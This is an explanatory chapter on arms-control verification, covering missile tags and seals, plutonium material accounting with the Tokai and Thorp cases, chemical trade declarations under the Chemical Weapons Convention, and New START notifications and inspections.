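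An owner can also move a number, for example by unscrewing the plate from a lawful missile and fixing it to an unlisted one on the day of an inspection. Making the plate impossible to remove is not enough if the part under it comes off. Fetter and Garwin gave the example of a permanent tag on a tank's fender, where a crew could move the fender from tank to tank. They suggested tagging the turret instead, because it accounts for much of a tank's value and is hard to exchange or conceal. A missile in a canister is harder to tag, because someone could swap the missile inside a tagged canister, and inspectors can't reach a tag on the missile itself unless the host opens the canister.

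### Particles, surfaces and seals

During the START talks, American laboratories tried to build tags that the Soviet Union could not copy or move. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) assessed the results for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for verification technology.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on American nuclear weapons, developed the reflective particle tag. A technician applies clear resin full of tiny mineral flakes to the missile and cures it, which fixes the flakes at random positions and angles. A reading device then lights the patch from 20 directions and records an image from each. At a later inspection the device repeats this, and a computer calculates how closely the new images match the old ones. To copy the tag, a forger would have to place the flakes so that they reflected light the same way from every direction.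 According to Tolk's *Reflective particle technology for identification of critical components*, the tags were designed to resist copying and transfer even after a very determined adversary had controlled them for years. American officials demonstrated the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989.

Pacific Northwest Laboratories tried to identify missiles by their casings instead of an added tag. Many casings consist of fibres set in resin, and small irregularities in the material reflect ultrasound in a pattern that differs from place to place. A scan of one agreed spot could therefore identify the missile, with no tag to peel off. In tests, the system very rarely matched scans of different pieces of casing, but it too often failed to match two scans of the same spot, partly because the scanner had to return to exactly the same position. In an inspection, such a failure would look like evidence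 that the host had swapped the missile. Fetter and Garwin had warned that frequent false alarms would damage trust and could help conceal cheating.

Seals show whether anyone has opened the canister. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made one from a loop of 18 glass fibres. Light leaked between nine of them in a pattern unique to each seal, and the other nine were for detecting tampering. The prototype had problems with its connectors and scanner, and in June 1991 the Department of Energy decided that it needed more development. Fetter and Garwin expected that seals would also burden the host, because inspectors would almost certainly have to be present to seal the canisters, and maintenance would become more complicated.

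Electronic tags use secret numbers in place of a physical pattern. In the simplest version that Fetter and Garwin described, the inspector sends the tag a single-use code. The tag replies with its serial number, the number of times it has been read, and a secret number, which it then erases. The inspector checks the secret number against a master list. A host that listens to the whole exchange does not learn the next secret number, so it cannot use what it hears to forge a tag. It could still try to extract the numbers from the chip, so the chip needs physical protection.

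| Method | What it resists | Main cost | Likely objection from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's serial number | Mistakes and careless cheating | Almost none | Shows the movements of individual weapons |
| Reflective particles | Copying and transfer | Special readers and trained inspectors | Foreign material on the weapon |
| Ultrasonic scan | Copying and transfer | Slow, exact scanning | Close examination of the casing |
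| Fibre-optic seal | Unnoticed opening of a canister | Visits to apply and check seals | Interference with maintenance |
| Electronic tag | Copying, if the chip stays secure | Development and long negotiations | Possible hidden sensors or transmitters |

The tags themselves were unlikely to cost too much. Fetter and Garwin calculated that tagging the more than 140,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items that NATO wanted to permit in Europe would cost about $2 billion, even if each tag cost about $15,000, the price of a new car at the time. Governments were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the forces that used this equipment.

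Espionage was a more serious objection. A tag might reveal that few of a country's missiles were ready for use, or it might guide an incoming warhead to its target. To reassure the owner, the other side could supply twice as many tags as needed and let the owner take apart a random half. This should rule out a hidden camera or homing device. Fully disclosing how a tag worked would reassure the owner further, but it would also help forgers.

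### Why START I did without high-security tags

Fuller (2006), who managed the Department of Energy's part of the American tag programme from 1990 to 1992, recalled the effort in *US START TID Development Program*. In 1988 or 1989, Livermore scientists working for the military's Joint Staff defeated the first version of Sandia's tag. The government then expanded the programme and usually had one laboratory develop a tag while another tried to defeat it. The laboratories concluded early that no commercial device was secure enough. Several of the methods based on random surface features did not hold up well in field conditions.

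After six years and $30 million, a Pentagon-led working group accepted two methods, an improved reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic scan. Fuller remembered that the Defense Department had made both ready for use. But Hill and colleagues reported that the scan's developers had recommended shelving it after the tests, and that the Defense Nuclear Agency took it no further.

In the last stage of the talks, the United States gave up high-technology tags and settled for the numbers that each owner put on its own missiles. Fuller did not know why, but he thought that one or both governments might have found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that the United States might simply have wanted to finish the treaty.

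The published record makes it hard to judge how secure the surviving tags were, because the government classified much of the work, especially the successful attacks. In general, the evidence that a tag resists tampering is only as good as the attempts people have made to defeat it, and an inspected state could have years alone with the tag and a large budget. The American programme's tests assumed an opponent with unlimited money, full knowledge of the design and no inspectors watching, which was far more severe than anything START I required.

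### A tag beside the weapon

The owner of a nuclear warhead may also worry that a tag touching it would affect safety or performance, and may not want foreigners close enough to read it. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed placing the tag next to the weapon instead, an idea known as the Buddy Tag. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) returned to this idea in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, part of a joint project between Sandia and Princeton University.

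The owner declares how many warheads it has, and the other side gives it one tag for each. The owner stores the tags near the warheads. When a warhead moves to another site, a tag has to go with it, but it can be any of the tags, so nobody can use them to trace a particular warhead.

An inspection begins with a call naming a site. From that moment, no warheads or tags may enter or leave. The host switches on the tags within a short time limit, and a motion sensor in each starts to record. When the inspectors arrive, perhaps a day or two later, they first check that the tags are genuine, that nobody has opened them and that none has moved. They then count the warheads from a distance and compare the total with the number of tags. If there are more warheads than tags, the host has to explain the difference.

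Suppose a state declares 50 warheads and receives 50 tags, but has 60 warheads, 30 at each of two depots. If it keeps 25 tags at each depot, inspectors will find five untagged warheads at whichever one they choose. The state can't bring five tags from the other depot, because the tags' sensors would show that they had been moved. It could keep 30 tags at one depot and 20 at the other, but then the inspectors would have an even chance of choosing the depot with ten untagged warheads.

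An ordinary declaration would let inspectors check that a depot held the listed number of warheads. Tags would also give them evidence that those warheads are part of the permitted total. DeLand and colleagues suggest that a state might keep secret how its warheads are distributed, since inspectors could accept warheads at any site that had enough tags. The other side would probably want wide access to the sites in return.

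The motion sensor has to detect slow, stealthy movement and ignore the vibrations of a working depot. The 2017 prototype combined a small off-the-shelf computer with accelerometers, gyroscopes and inclinometers, and its batteries lasted more than 24 hours. Its light was yellow until the tag had been still for the required time, then green, and it turned red if the tag moved. The prototype was meant to report any displacement of more than one metre and none of less than 75 centimetres. The team admitted that these figures were somewhat arbitrary, since the purpose is to detect whether the tag has come from another site. One reviewer suggested using a satellite-navigation receiver costing under $20. It would be accurate only to a few metres, but that would be enough to detect a move from another depot kilometres away.

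The tests so far have mostly covered motion detection. The team ran its detection software on movements recorded against industrial noise. Glaser (2021) described these as initial tests in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, a set of slides with the same title as the report. He wanted more work on low-frequency noise and on the smallest acceleration the tag could detect. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020) describes a later version that uses an accelerometer free of export controls. The developers tested it extensively indoors and outdoors.

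The experts who reviewed the 2017 design for Sandia considered it completely dependent on the tag's unique identifier and on the measures that would reveal tampering, so a good motion sensor alone would not make the tag secure. DeLand and colleagues had not yet carried out a vulnerability analysis but listed it as one of the next steps. They also needed to cut the price, because the sensor and the metal enclosure each cost several thousand dollars and a treaty might require several thousand tags.

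Even a perfect Buddy Tag would leave two ways to cheat. The host could replace real warheads with dummies and hide the real ones elsewhere, and the inspectors would still find the right number of tags. Seals or radiation measurements on a random sample would help, but they would bring back some of the intrusion that the tags were meant to avoid. The host could also smuggle surplus warheads out between the call and the inspectors' arrival, so someone has to watch the site during that time. Sandia's original idea was for missiles, which fit into only a few buildings and are hard to drive away unnoticed. Warheads are smaller, so searching for them and watching the site would both be much more intrusive, and the project did not try to work out how to guard the perimeter.

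### Tags that report their location

Fetter and Garwin also considered tags that would record their own movements. If a satellite photographed a missile on a highway, the owner could later use the records to show that a tagged missile had been there at the time. If no tag had recorded that location, the missile would be illegal. The owner could wait to release the records until the missiles had moved, or give only the map square for each position.

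A radio beacon would provide the information sooner, but attackers could use it to find the missile. Fetter and Garwin suggested having each beacon transmit once every ten days, at an unpredictable time. If the missiles moved daily, the other side would know the positions of only about a tenth of them at any moment. Fetter and Garwin rejected the simpler solution of letting the owner switch off continuous beacons in a crisis, because the silence could look like preparation for war. The other side might then feel pressure to strike before the missiles moved from their last known positions.

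Since then, satellite navigation has made location tags much easier to build. In 2022, three years after the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, researchers proposed using such tags to verify limits on where missiles may be based. For example, Russia might promise to keep certain missiles east of the Urals, and the United States to keep similar ones out of Europe. Each side would fix a tag to each of its launchers or canisters while the other side watched, at a site the owner chose away from sensitive bases. The tags would then report their locations by radio, so routine inspections could be much rarer.

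For this purpose, a tag could report only whether it was inside the agreed area. An error of several kilometres would rarely matter, and the report would be of little use for aiming a weapon. To protect current positions completely, the owner could release more exact locations after a delay. False navigation signals can cause a receiver to calculate the wrong position, so the tag might need several antennas to detect them or an inertial system that works without outside signals. Inertial systems build up errors, so they would need regular resets at a known place.

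These tags would make it easier to monitor missiles that the owner had agreed to tag. An untagged missile west of the Urals would send no signal, so the other side would have to find it by satellite or some other means.

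## Accounting for material that cannot be numbered

A serial number or tag has to be attached to an object, so neither can be used on plutonium dissolved in acid. Once a plant operator has poured two batches into one tank, drawn off half and diluted the rest, nobody can tell which plutonium came from which batch. Powders and gases present the same problem. Inspectors call material in these forms bulk material and track it by measuring its quantity.

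Nuclear material is still in countable form much of the time. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are numbered bundles of metal rods, so an inspector can count them and read the numbers much as she would with missiles. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, receive and ship the uranium as a compound in numbered steel cylinders. But the number identifies only the cylinder. Someone could remove some of the uranium or replace it with less enriched uranium, so inspectors also have to weigh the cylinders and measure what is inside.

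A fuel assembly stops being a countable item at a reprocessing plant, where machines chop up the used fuel rods and dissolve the pieces in nitric acid so that the plutonium can be separated from the uranium and waste. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes how much liquid an operator would have to take to steal eight kilograms of plutonium. Just after dissolving, a litre might contain two grams, so the operator would need about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive solution. Near the end of the process, 30 to 40 litres would be enough. The plant then usually turns the plutonium into a powder and seals it in cans, so inspectors can count items again.

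### How the accounts work

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement (INFCIRC/153) sets the rules for states without nuclear weapons. Each state must run its own system of accounting and control, which collects figures from plant operators and sends them to the agency. Inspectors check these figures against their own measurements. They look for diversion, the secret removal of declared material, but they do not have to find out who took it or whether it went into a bomb.

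The accounts divide each plant into material balance areas, which are parts of the plant where staff can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. A reprocessing plant often has three, one for the fuel store and the dissolving machinery, one for the chemical process and one for the finished product. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, and for years safeguards experts wanted more of them. But each area needs its own reports, so the IAEA came to prefer collecting more data within existing areas.

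A state's initial report on its material serves as the baseline. The state then sends three kinds of report, according to the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*. An inventory change report records movements in and out. A physical inventory listing records, batch by batch, what staff found when they took stock. A material balance report compares the two. The entries use codes for where staff measured a batch and for its physical and chemical form (IAEA, 2017).

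Operators of large plants normally take a full physical inventory once a year. They have to stop the process, clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve any anomalies, which takes about a week. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, which specialists abbreviate to MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Known losses count as removals, as shipments do. Plutonium slowly decays into other elements, and some of it leaves the process in waste. *Data*, a compilation by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, lists such changes in Japan's accounts for 2004. One set of entries shows 5.9 kg of plutonium moved to waste, 4.3 kg recovered from waste, 1.6 kg lost to decay and 1.0 kg unaccounted for.

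The calculation is informative only if staff have measured every term separately. If an operator does not measure the waste and assumes it contains all the material that did not reach the product store, the MUF will be zero every year, even if someone is stealing plutonium.

### How much would matter

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to decide how large a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. This is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 5%.

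The significant quantity guides the planning of inspections. People often describe it as the minimum needed for a weapon, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* calls a mistake. A loss of 7 kg of plutonium would not be harmless just because it fell below the significant quantity.

The agency also set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA may extend these times in states where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

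### A small plant with 4 kg missing

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but staff measure 246 kg. The material unaccounted for is

200 + 1,000 − 950 − 246 = 4 kg.

Each of these figures comes from weighing, sampling or chemical analysis and has some error. Suppose the errors combine to a standard deviation of 3 kg. If nothing is missing, the result will fall within 3 kg of zero in about two years out of three, but a shortfall of 4 kg or more will appear by chance in about 9% of years.

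If someone has removed 8 kg, a full significant quantity, the plant should show a shortfall of about 8 kg, but measurement error would reduce it to 4 kg or less in about 9% of years. The 4 kg result is halfway between no loss and a loss of 8 kg, so it favours neither explanation. Inspectors can measure again or check the camera recordings to try to find out which is correct.

### A large plant and the factor of 3.3

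Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation of its annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors need a threshold above which they treat a shortfall as an alarm. If they want false alarms in only 5% of honest years, they have to set it 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is about 132 kg here. A true loss of 132 kg would trip this alarm only half the time, because in the other half the errors would push the result below the threshold. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The two margins add up to 3.29, or about 3.3, and

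3.3 × 80 = 264 kg,

which is 33 significant quantities. If someone took only 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off with a probability of about 6%, barely above the 5% when nothing is missing.

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known estimate of this kind in 1990. His estimate was for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and assumed the 1% error that the IAEA then expected at reprocessing plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives Miller's result as 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment got 211 kg for a plant of the same size because it assumed the fuel contained less plutonium.

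| Case | Standard deviation of annual balance (kg) | Loss detectable with 95% probability (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% error | 80 | 264 | 33 |
| Miller's estimate for Rokkasho, 1% error | 75 | 246 | 31 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1% error | 64 | 211 | 26 |
| The same plant, 0.2% error | 12.8 | 42 | 5 |
| Design target for Thorp, a British plant | 6.7 | 22 | 3 |

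The detectable loss depends far more on the assumed error than on the plant's exact size. Thorp's designers hoped that, after a thorough washout of the equipment, the material balance would be much more accurate than Miller's 1% implies. If they achieved this, the detectable loss would fall by more than 90% but still be almost three significant quantities. However, this accuracy was a target, and in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1% for a reprocessing plant.

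Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security did after the attacks of September 2001. This would help at a plant with small errors. But at the plant with the 80 kg error, inspectors who wanted a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg loss from the annual balance alone would get false alarms in about 94% of the years when nothing was missing.

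### The IAEA's replies

Until the mid-1980s, the IAEA used a standard that reprocessing plants could meet. The goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of the year's throughput, whichever was larger. At the 8,000 kg plant, this would have been 264 kg. The agency left the standard out of its revised criteria in 1991. Some observers saw this as a move towards stricter accounting, although it did not improve the measurements. Lyman suspects that it served to hide how poorly the conventional methods performed.

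IAEA officials maintained that inspectors could safeguard large plants, and one of their main arguments was that material balances could be calculated more often. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that at an 800-tonne plant with a 1% error, the standard deviation of a monthly balance would be 5.3 kg. A sudden loss would then be detectable at about 17 kg, compared with 211 kg for an annual balance. But a thief could still take two-thirds of a kilogram a month, well within the monthly error, and have 8 kg after a year.

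Adding up the monthly results helps detect slow theft if the errors are random. Twelve independent monthly errors of 5.3 kg partly cancel, leaving a combined error of about 18 kg, compared with 64 kg for the annual balance. But if a tank gauge always reads 1% high, its errors accumulate. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that such biases persisted at about ten times the levels specialists were aiming for.

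Operators cannot shut down a large plant every week to take stock, so under near-real-time accountancy they estimate the stock daily or weekly while the plant runs. At Thorp, more than 80% of the plutonium in process might be in tanks where instruments can measure it directly, and computer models estimate much of the rest. The operator first runs the plant for a long period in which inspectors are satisfied that nobody is diverting anything. The average discrepancy over this period shows the plant's usual bias, and later results are compared against it.

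An operator that planned to cheat could spoil this baseline by adding and withdrawing small amounts of plutonium at random, so that the plant's normal errors looked larger than they were. The IAEA meant to guard against this by comparing results from similar plants, but very few existed and most had unique designs. Estimates from the mid-1980s put the smallest loss the method could detect at a large plant between 15 and 30 kg. Some safeguards experts thought the method might detect a sudden loss as small as 8 kg.

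The agency's other argument concerned containment and surveillance (walls, seals and cameras). Anyone who diverts plutonium has to get it out of the building. Thick shielding surrounds the process area because the material is so radioactive, and cameras cover the places where staff handle fuel assemblies and cans of powder. But pipes and instrument lines pass through the shielding at more than 1,000 points, so inspectors have to check the plant against its drawings during construction, because radiation keeps them away from much of it once it is running.

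The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that judging safeguards by the material balance alone underrates them, but it found the contribution of walls and cameras very hard to quantify. The main difficulty in weighing the IAEA's case is that an inspector can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal a loss of 8 kg, but not the chance that a hidden pipe has escaped notice. The Office also noted that a government wanting a bomb would probably prefer to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a large arsenal openly, since taking one bomb's worth a year from an inspected plant would be difficult and risky. That may explain why a state would not cheat in this way, but it does not make the accounts more accurate.

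A leak at Thorp later tested this kind of accounting by accident. A pipe feeding one of the plant's measuring tanks broke, and over about nine months 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked out, containing some 190 kg of plutonium. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at the plant as fully operational. The accounts showed the first sign of trouble, before the safety instruments did, but only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. Staff took another month to confirm the leak. The loss equalled more than 20 significant quantities, and nobody was trying to hide it. As of 2005, Lyman had also found no published claim that the system designed for Rokkasho, then the most advanced in the world, would meet the IAEA's detection goals.

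### The missing plutonium at Tokai

The best-documented discrepancies under IAEA inspection occurred at two plants in Tokai, Japan. One made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. After it opened in 1988, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled plutonium, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for.

The operator believed that all of this was in the gloveboxes, and American experts had helped it build an instrument to measure the powder in place. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg on 69 kg, so even if the readings matched the shortfall, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused.

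The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public in 1994. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, Japanese officials admitted that they had known of the problem since 1988 but insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had verified it. The operator then agreed to remove the old gloveboxes, clean them out and install new ones, which cost about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had therefore been in the plant, but establishing this took two years of physical work after the disclosure.

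The second case concerned the Tokai reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977. The problem there was a shipper–receiver difference, the gap between what a sender reports and what the recipient measures. The power company calculates the amount of plutonium in used fuel from the fuel's history in the reactor, and the reprocessing plant makes the first measurement, after dissolving the fuel.

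By September 2002 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the power companies had calculated. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government announced the shortfall in January 2003 and denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly. The IAEA had been working on the problem for years, and in 1996 agreed with Japan to take random samples from the plant's liquid waste tanks. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that no plutonium had been diverted.

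In April 2003 the science ministry, MEXT, published a reconciliation that it had worked out with the operator and the IAEA. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting, found three causes that together explained 147 kg:

| Part of the difference | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Washed from filters into liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 |
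| Lost to radioactive decay before the plant measured the fuel | 29 |
| Left on the chopped metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The largest item was plutonium washed off the filters that removed undissolved residue, which went straight to the waste tanks without passing the point where the plant measured its receipts. Better analysis put the plutonium still in those tanks at 94 kg, and another 17 kg had gone on to a plant that turns the waste into glass. The ministry rounded the total to 110 kg and subtracted 4 kg that had passed through the measuring tank and so was not part of the difference.

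*Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reported that the ministry had blamed the original figure on a computational error. This is a fair description of the 29 kg lost to decay, which the accounts had left out before 1994, but a poor one of the 106 kg of real plutonium that had flowed past the measuring tank for years.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. MEXT considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the corrections so precisely, because plutonium in metal scrap and liquid waste is hard to measure. His doubt seems fair, since a 10% error in the waste figure alone would exceed a significant quantity. The conclusion that nobody had stolen the 59 kg (more than seven significant quantities) therefore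 had to depend on seals, cameras and inspections as well as on the accounts. MEXT cited these measures to support its conclusion, and conceded that the correction had taken too long.

Totals can also be wrong when the items are countable. In March 2011 a Japanese power company loaded fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor at Genkai, but the reactor did not start up. *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) found that Japan left this fuel out of its voluntary public declarations of civilian plutonium for both 2011 and 2012. The omission was three times the original discrepancy at the reprocessing plant. Better instruments would not have prevented it, because the declarations had no category for unused fuel inside a reactor.

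### Chemicals in ordinary trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far larger flows of bulk material but accounts for them much less precisely. Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons are also used in plastics, detergents or inks, and a treaty could hardly require a measured balance for every factory that handles them. The Convention instead sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

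Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard agent, and a few of their immediate ingredients. A state may have no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. If one state plans to send any to another, both must usually notify the inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), at least 30 days beforehand. The OPCW can therefore match the two notices for a shipment.

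Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard agent and some inks. A state must declare each plant site that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of such a chemical in a year. For a few highly toxic ones, the threshold is 100 kg or 1 kg. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, and the threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year. A small workshop that stays below these limits can lawfully remain off the register.

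States also declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they imported and exported during the year, broken down by trading partner. This gives the OPCW a record of the same trade from both governments. The figures often differ, and the OPCW has to ask both governments to explain.

A shipment of 40 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in detergents and cosmetics, might leave one country on 28 December and reach another on 9 January. The exporter would declare 40 tonnes for the old year and the importer would declare none, although both reported honestly. Mismatches also arise when a cargo passes through a third country and the importer names that country as the source. Weak mixtures can cause them too, because states need not declare these mixtures and two governments may set the threshold at different concentrations.

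Most of the uncertainty in a plutonium balance comes from the measuring instruments. Trade figures for a chemical such as triethanolamine can disagree even when both governments weigh it accurately, because they may record the same drum in different years or under different countries. Common rules on dates and origins would remove many of these mismatches and make a real diversion easier to spot. Even matching figures would show only that the chemical had arrived, and inspectors would have to visit the buyer to find out what it was used for.

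## Keeping the register current and inspecting it by sample

A baseline starts to go out of date as soon as inspectors have checked it, because factories finish new missiles, crews remove old ones from their silos for repair, and spares move between depots. Under New START, each side had to report such changes to the other in standard messages called notifications. The Defense Department published the blank forms, which show what each side had to report at every stage of a missile's life.

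### One missile from factory to scrap

Suppose a Russian factory built a missile for a mobile launcher and gave it the number 4417. Because the missile used solid fuel, Russia had to send a notification at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. The notification form, number 9, had fields for the missile type, the number of missiles leaving, their identifiers, the factory's name and coordinates, and the exit date. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the advance notice gave the other side a chance to confirm the exit by satellite.

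Every message also had a reference number. The heading RNC/SOA 15-0212/9, for example, would mark Russia's 212th treaty message of 2015, sent on form 9. Because each side numbered its messages in order, the recipient could tell if one was missing. When a change followed from an event already reported, the sender cited the earlier message's number, so analysts could trace an entry's history.

Missile 4417 goes from the factory to a storage depot, and some months later to a missile base. Russia reports each move within five days on form 3, the general form for changes to the register. The form has room for linked changes, so for the move to the base, one part would subtract the missile from the depot's total and another would add it to the base's, each with the identifier and the date. When a crew loads the missile onto a launcher, Russia sends form 3 again and lists number 4417 under deployed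 missiles.

Changes in warhead numbers were exempt from the five-day reporting deadline, so each side's figures for the other's warheads could be months old by the time the next full report arrived.

Elimination, the treaty's term for destroying a missile so that it no longer counts, took three notifications, each including the missile's identifier. For a solid-fuelled missile, workers could blow up the first stage, or burn out its fuel and then cut the casing in half or make a hole in it at least a metre wide. They could also wash out the fuel and crush or cut the casing. After burning or washing, they had to leave the remains in the open for 30 or 60 days so that satellites could see them. American inspectors could visit during the first 30 days and read the identifier. A missile also left the register if it was fired in a test, which Russia would report on form 3.

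| Event | Form | Deadline | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile leaves the factory | 9 | 48 hours before | Type, identifier, factory, date |
| Missile moves from depot to base | 3 | 5 days after | Identifier, both places, new totals, date |
| Crew loads it onto a launcher | 3 | 5 days after | Identifier, new status, base, date |
| Owner plans to eliminate it | 21 | 30 days before | Identifier, place, planned start |
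| Work begins | 22 | 5 days after | Identifier, place, method |
| Work ends | 23 | 5 days after | Identifier, date, where to view the remains |

### Full reports and daily messages

The first full exchange of data was due within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. After that, each side reported its figures as of 1 March and 1 September every year, and had 30 days to send the report.

Analysts could check the notifications and the full reports against each other by taking the September report, applying every notification since then, and comparing the result with the March report. If the March report listed missile 4417 at a base and no notification had mentioned its arrival, then either a notification was missing or one of the reports was wrong. Each side could use one form to ask the other to explain an unclear notification and another to correct a mistake.

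START I had required far more kinds of message than New START. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists about 150 for START I, while New START's forms are numbered only up to 43. Some of the START I messages dealt with planned gaps in the record. If a party dispersed its forces for operational reasons, as it might in a crisis, it could announce that it was suspending notifications and inspections. When the dispersal ended, the party had to send a fresh set of data and all the notifications it had held back. The register could therefore fall months behind and still be brought up to date, as long as the owner supplied the missing history.

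By 1 February 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START and carried out 328 inspections, according to State Department figures quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). That is almost six notifications a day over 12 years. The inspection count is final, because both sides halted visits in March 2020 due to the pandemic and never resumed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* had already reported 328 inspections, along with 19,852 notifications. The final number of notifications was somewhat higher than 25,449, because Russia didn't stop sending them until 28 February 2023, when it suspended its participation in the treaty, according to the State Department (2023). The United States stopped its daily notifications that June.

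### Eighteen inspections a year

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, were at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were at places such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and sites formerly on the register.

The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the team leader had until four hours after landing to name the site. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, and anything large enough to hold one, from leaving the site, and 24 hours to bring the team there.

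At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader picked one missile, and the host opened it and showed the front section with a cover over each reentry vehicle, so the inspectors could count the vehicles without seeing what they looked like. The inspectors could also check one silo that the host had declared empty and read the identifiers on all the spare missiles at the base. At a depot, they could read the identifier on every stored missile and look inside canisters that were supposed to be empty.

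A host might have tried to spoil an inspection by moving most of a base's missiles away beforehand. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were there, the team leader could choose another site or go home, and going home did not use up one of the ten visits.

Both sides seem to have used every inspection they were allowed. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The total of 328 inspections equals nine years at the combined limit of 36 a year, plus four more before the pandemic.

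### Why entry and exit matter most

At any time, the number of missiles a state holds is

baseline + missiles built − missiles destroyed or fired.

Moving a missile from one base to another does not change the total number of missiles. If a clerk records the wrong depot for missile 4417, inspectors may find the mistake on their next visit, because the missile is on the list and they can look for it. But nobody looks for a missile that left the factory unreported and never got an entry, or for one that its owner reported as destroyed but kept. If inspectors could witness every missile entering and leaving the stock, they could calculate the total from the baseline without searching the country, although any error in the baseline would remain in the total.

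The INF Treaty had an unusually strict control on entry: each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. One of its stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20, so the plant could conceivably have shipped SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. The inspectors watched the exits around the clock, and they could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and have up to eight canisters a year opened. The United States later installed an X-ray machine that could show part of the missile inside a closed canister. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned.

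The inspectors at the gate could see everything large that left Votkinsk, but they could not have detected a secret factory somewhere else. This kind of monitoring is therefore most useful when a weapon is so hard to make that only a few plants can produce it, and the other side knows where those plants are.

New START dropped the monitoring at Votkinsk that START I had continued. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had agreed to end it, and Russia rebuffed later American attempts to restore it. The 48-hour notice replaced the monitoring. The Union expected that the notices, identifiers, data exchanges and base inspections would together reveal any militarily significant breach.

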